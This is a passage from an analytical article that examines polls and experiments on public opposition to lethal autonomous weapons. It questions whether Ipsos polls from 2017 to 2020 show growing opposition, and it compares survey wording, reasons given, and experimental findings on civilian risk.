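The word "lethal" probably raised opposition by making respondents think of weapons that kill people rather than ones that shoot down missiles. The effect of "would be" is harder to predict. It made the weapons sound hypothetical, and people may be more relaxed or more cautious about a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

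Opinion may also have changed. The Campaign was active throughout these two years, and by May 2018 the Chinese government had called for a ban on using the weapons, which could have influenced Chinese respondents. The panels may have changed too. Ipsos did not re-interview its 2017 respondents, and its Chinese, Turkish and Russian samples were more affluent and connected than the population. Those three countries had the two largest rises and the largest fall.

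None of these explanations accounts for all the changes. New wording should shift answers in roughly the same direction everywhere, unless the translations differed, so it does not easily explain the ten-point fall in Russia. Changes in the panels could explain odd results in single countries, but they would have to coincide in many countries to move the average by five points. The data can't separate the three explanations because the year, the wording and the respondents all changed together. To isolate the effect of the wording, Ipsos would have had to show the old text to half of its 2018 respondents and the new text to the other half.

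The third poll used the same wording, so it partly checks whether the result holds in a different year. Ipsos interviewed 20,505 people in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021 and found 61% opposed, 21% in favour and 17% without an opinion. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* both put opposition at 62%, but the Campaign's own country figures average 61.4%. The average for the original 23 countries is 61.5% (1,414 ÷ 23), almost exactly the 2018 level. Ipsos had also raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74. Older people were more likely to be opposed, so the figure would probably have been slightly lower with the old age range.

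The only rise in the series therefore came when the wording changed. The third poll, which Ipsos described as "confirming gains" in opposition since 2017, shows only that the new question produced the same average twice. This is evidence against a steady rise in opposition, but it fits a wording effect and a single real shift before December 2018 equally well.

Opposition in individual countries still changed between polls with identical wording. From 2018 to 2020 it rose by 16 points in Brazil and 11 in Japan, and fell by 12 in France, almost to its 2017 level. Swings of this size suggest that the result for one country in one poll is less reliable than its credibility interval implies. Russia, for example, had the highest opposition in 2017 but was below the average in both later polls. The average across countries is steadier because many of the swings cancel out.

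### The reasons opponents chose

In 2018 Ipsos also asked opponents which of several concerns they had, a question it had not asked in 2017. Of these opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% said the weapons would be unaccountable, 45% worried about technical failures, 21% thought the weapons would be illegal and 10% thought they would be too expensive. The results in 2020 were very similar.

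In 2018, 70% of Russian opponents chose the moral statement, as did 62% of opponents in Peru and about two-thirds in China and India, so moral objections were not limited to the West. In Argentina and Mexico, though, more opponents chose accountability (about three-quarters) than the moral statement (fewer than six in ten).

Opponents of the weapons chose their reasons from a list, in a poll that the Campaign had commissioned. They could tick as many reasons as they liked, and on average ticked about two. Their answers don't show whether someone who ticked both "moral line" and "technical failures" would drop the objection if the weapons proved reliable. The 66% who ticked "moral line" are also a share of the 61% who were opposed, so they make up only about 40% of all respondents.

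### Later surveys with different questions

A 2019 YouGov poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 73% in favour of a ban across ten European countries (Human Rights Watch, *Europe poll supports killer robots ban*, 2019). The Campaign's *New European poll shows 73% favour banning killer robots* acknowledged that the Ipsos polls had instead measured opposition to use, but still concluded from the comparison that there was a "clear and growing desire" for action. The comparison can't show growth, because a person may find a weapon tolerable and still want a treaty that keeps it from rivals. Support for a ban could therefore exceed opposition to use without anyone changing their mind.

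Ipsos next surveyed the subject for Lex International, the pro-treaty organisation. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes interviews with 20,025 adults in 27 countries between 20 September and 4 October 2024. The survey asked about developing the weapons as well as using them, and it included all of the original 23 countries except Russia. The announcement describes the method but gives no percentages, so it does not show whether the trend continued after 2020. It includes a warning that would have been useful in 2017, that the country average is not adjusted for population and is "not intended to suggest a total result".

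Ipsos (2026) reported in November that 66% of people across 30 countries believed an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, and that concern about such a system escaping human control had risen sharply. People who see this danger may oppose autonomous weapons, or may want their own country to have them first.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues, who registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 adult internet users in each country between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three of the uses were lethal and differed in how much they left to a human:

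- AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes (decision support).
- AI suggests attack options during combat, which the study treats as keeping a human in control.
- An AI-controlled defence system detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

Respondents also used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with the statement that using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable. The table gives the average answers in the seven countries that were also in the 2017 poll.

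| Country | Identifies targets | Suggests attacks | Destroys enemy units alone | "Morally unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 5.52 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 5.15 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 4.98 |

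Removing the human lowered the ratings most. In these countries, the ratings fell by at most 0.22 points between the first two uses, but by 0.25 to 0.65 between the second and the third. This supports the idea behind the 2017 question, that people care whether a human makes the decision to attack.

The fully autonomous system scored above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except the United Kingdom. Spaniards gave it 4.87, although 66% of the Spanish sample had opposed autonomous weapons in 2017. Opinion may have softened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but these figures can't show that. The item described a defensive system that attacks "enemy units", which is easier to accept than autonomous weapons in general, and an average rating can't be converted into a percentage opposed.

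The averages also leave out people who gave no rating. In France, only 674 of 1,000 respondents rated the autonomous system. Across the nine countries, people who rated none of the six uses tended to have stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy, so the published averages probably overstate acceptance.

The last two columns of the table are the most useful for interpreting the 2017 poll because they come from the same people in the same survey. Most of these publics leaned towards calling lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable, but also towards calling a particular one appropriate. Some of this may come from a tendency to agree with any statement in a survey, but it also suggests that many people object to these weapons in general and make an exception for a defensive example. Ipsos asked a general question in 2017, so its poll probably captured the objection without the exceptions.

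### Whether opposition depends on the circumstances

The political scientist Michael Horowitz had made a similar point before Ipsos ran its first poll. In a 2016 experiment, he varied the context in which Americans considered autonomous weapons. Support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary, as he reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), an article on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva. On this view, the 56% opposition in the Ipsos poll shows how people react when nobody has given them a reason to want the weapons, whereas governments would give them reasons in a real war.

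Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion* (2023), tested a different circumstance, the risk of hitting the wrong people. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. Respondents chose between sending a drone whose human pilot picks the target and one whose computer program does. They were randomly assigned different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

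| Information about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

The 7% is the published figure, and the other three are calculated from the article's odds ratios. The large increase came between equal risk and a modest advantage for the autonomous drone. A larger advantage made no further statistically significant difference.

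Estimates from a separate group of 300 Americans help explain the low starting point. With no information about risk, these respondents put the chance of misidentifying a target at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many people who reject these weapons seem to assume that the machine will make more mistakes. The researchers conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if the weapons turn out to be better at telling targets from civilians, and that a ban could then become hard to sustain.

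Accountability mattered less than the Ipsos polls suggest. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful killings did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. Only 8 of the 216 people who had received no risk information mentioned responsibility when asked to explain their choice in their own words. In the Ipsos polls, more than half of opponents chose accountability from a list.

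The finding on risk seems to hold outside the United States and for targets other than terrorists. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, repeated the test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

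These experiments are good evidence that opposition is conditional for many people, but they do not show that the 2017 result was wrong. Ipsos asked whether people supported using autonomous weapons at all. In the 2022 experiment the strike was going ahead either way, and anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick a drone. A person could oppose both and still choose the one less likely to kill civilians. The favourable condition was also hypothetical, since the researchers wrote in 2023 that no existing technology could distinguish lawful targets as well as human judgement. About a third of respondents still preferred the human pilot when the autonomous drone was much safer for civilians.

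The closest comparison to the 2017 question is an American survey that Charli Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva in June 2013 and later presented in Geneva. Of 1,000 Americans, 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed, while 26% were in favour and 18% were not sure. In a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, whom the weapons are supposed to protect.

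In their written explanations, many people who answered "not sure" or were "somewhat" in favour expressed serious reservations and wanted caution until they knew more. This partly answers Horowitz, because it suggests that people without much information lean against the weapons even when they don't say so outright. It does not show that they would stay opposed after hearing a good argument. Horowitz wrote that the two of them agreed on a lot, including what the experiment had shown, and differed mainly over survey methods.

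Carpenter's survey largely lacked the arguments that might change people's minds. Carpenter noted on Good Authority that almost nobody thought autonomous weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians. Nine years later, the drone experiment gave respondents a closely related reason, fewer mistaken attacks on civilians, and most chose the machine.

Carpenter's figure also casts doubt on the claim that American opposition was growing. Opposition in the United States was 55% in Carpenter's 2013 survey, 45% in Ipsos' first poll in 2017, 52% in its second and 55% in its third in 2020. The 2013 survey used a different pollster and question, so the match with 2020 may be a coincidence. But the 2017 result is the lowest of the four, which makes it a poor starting point for measuring a trend.
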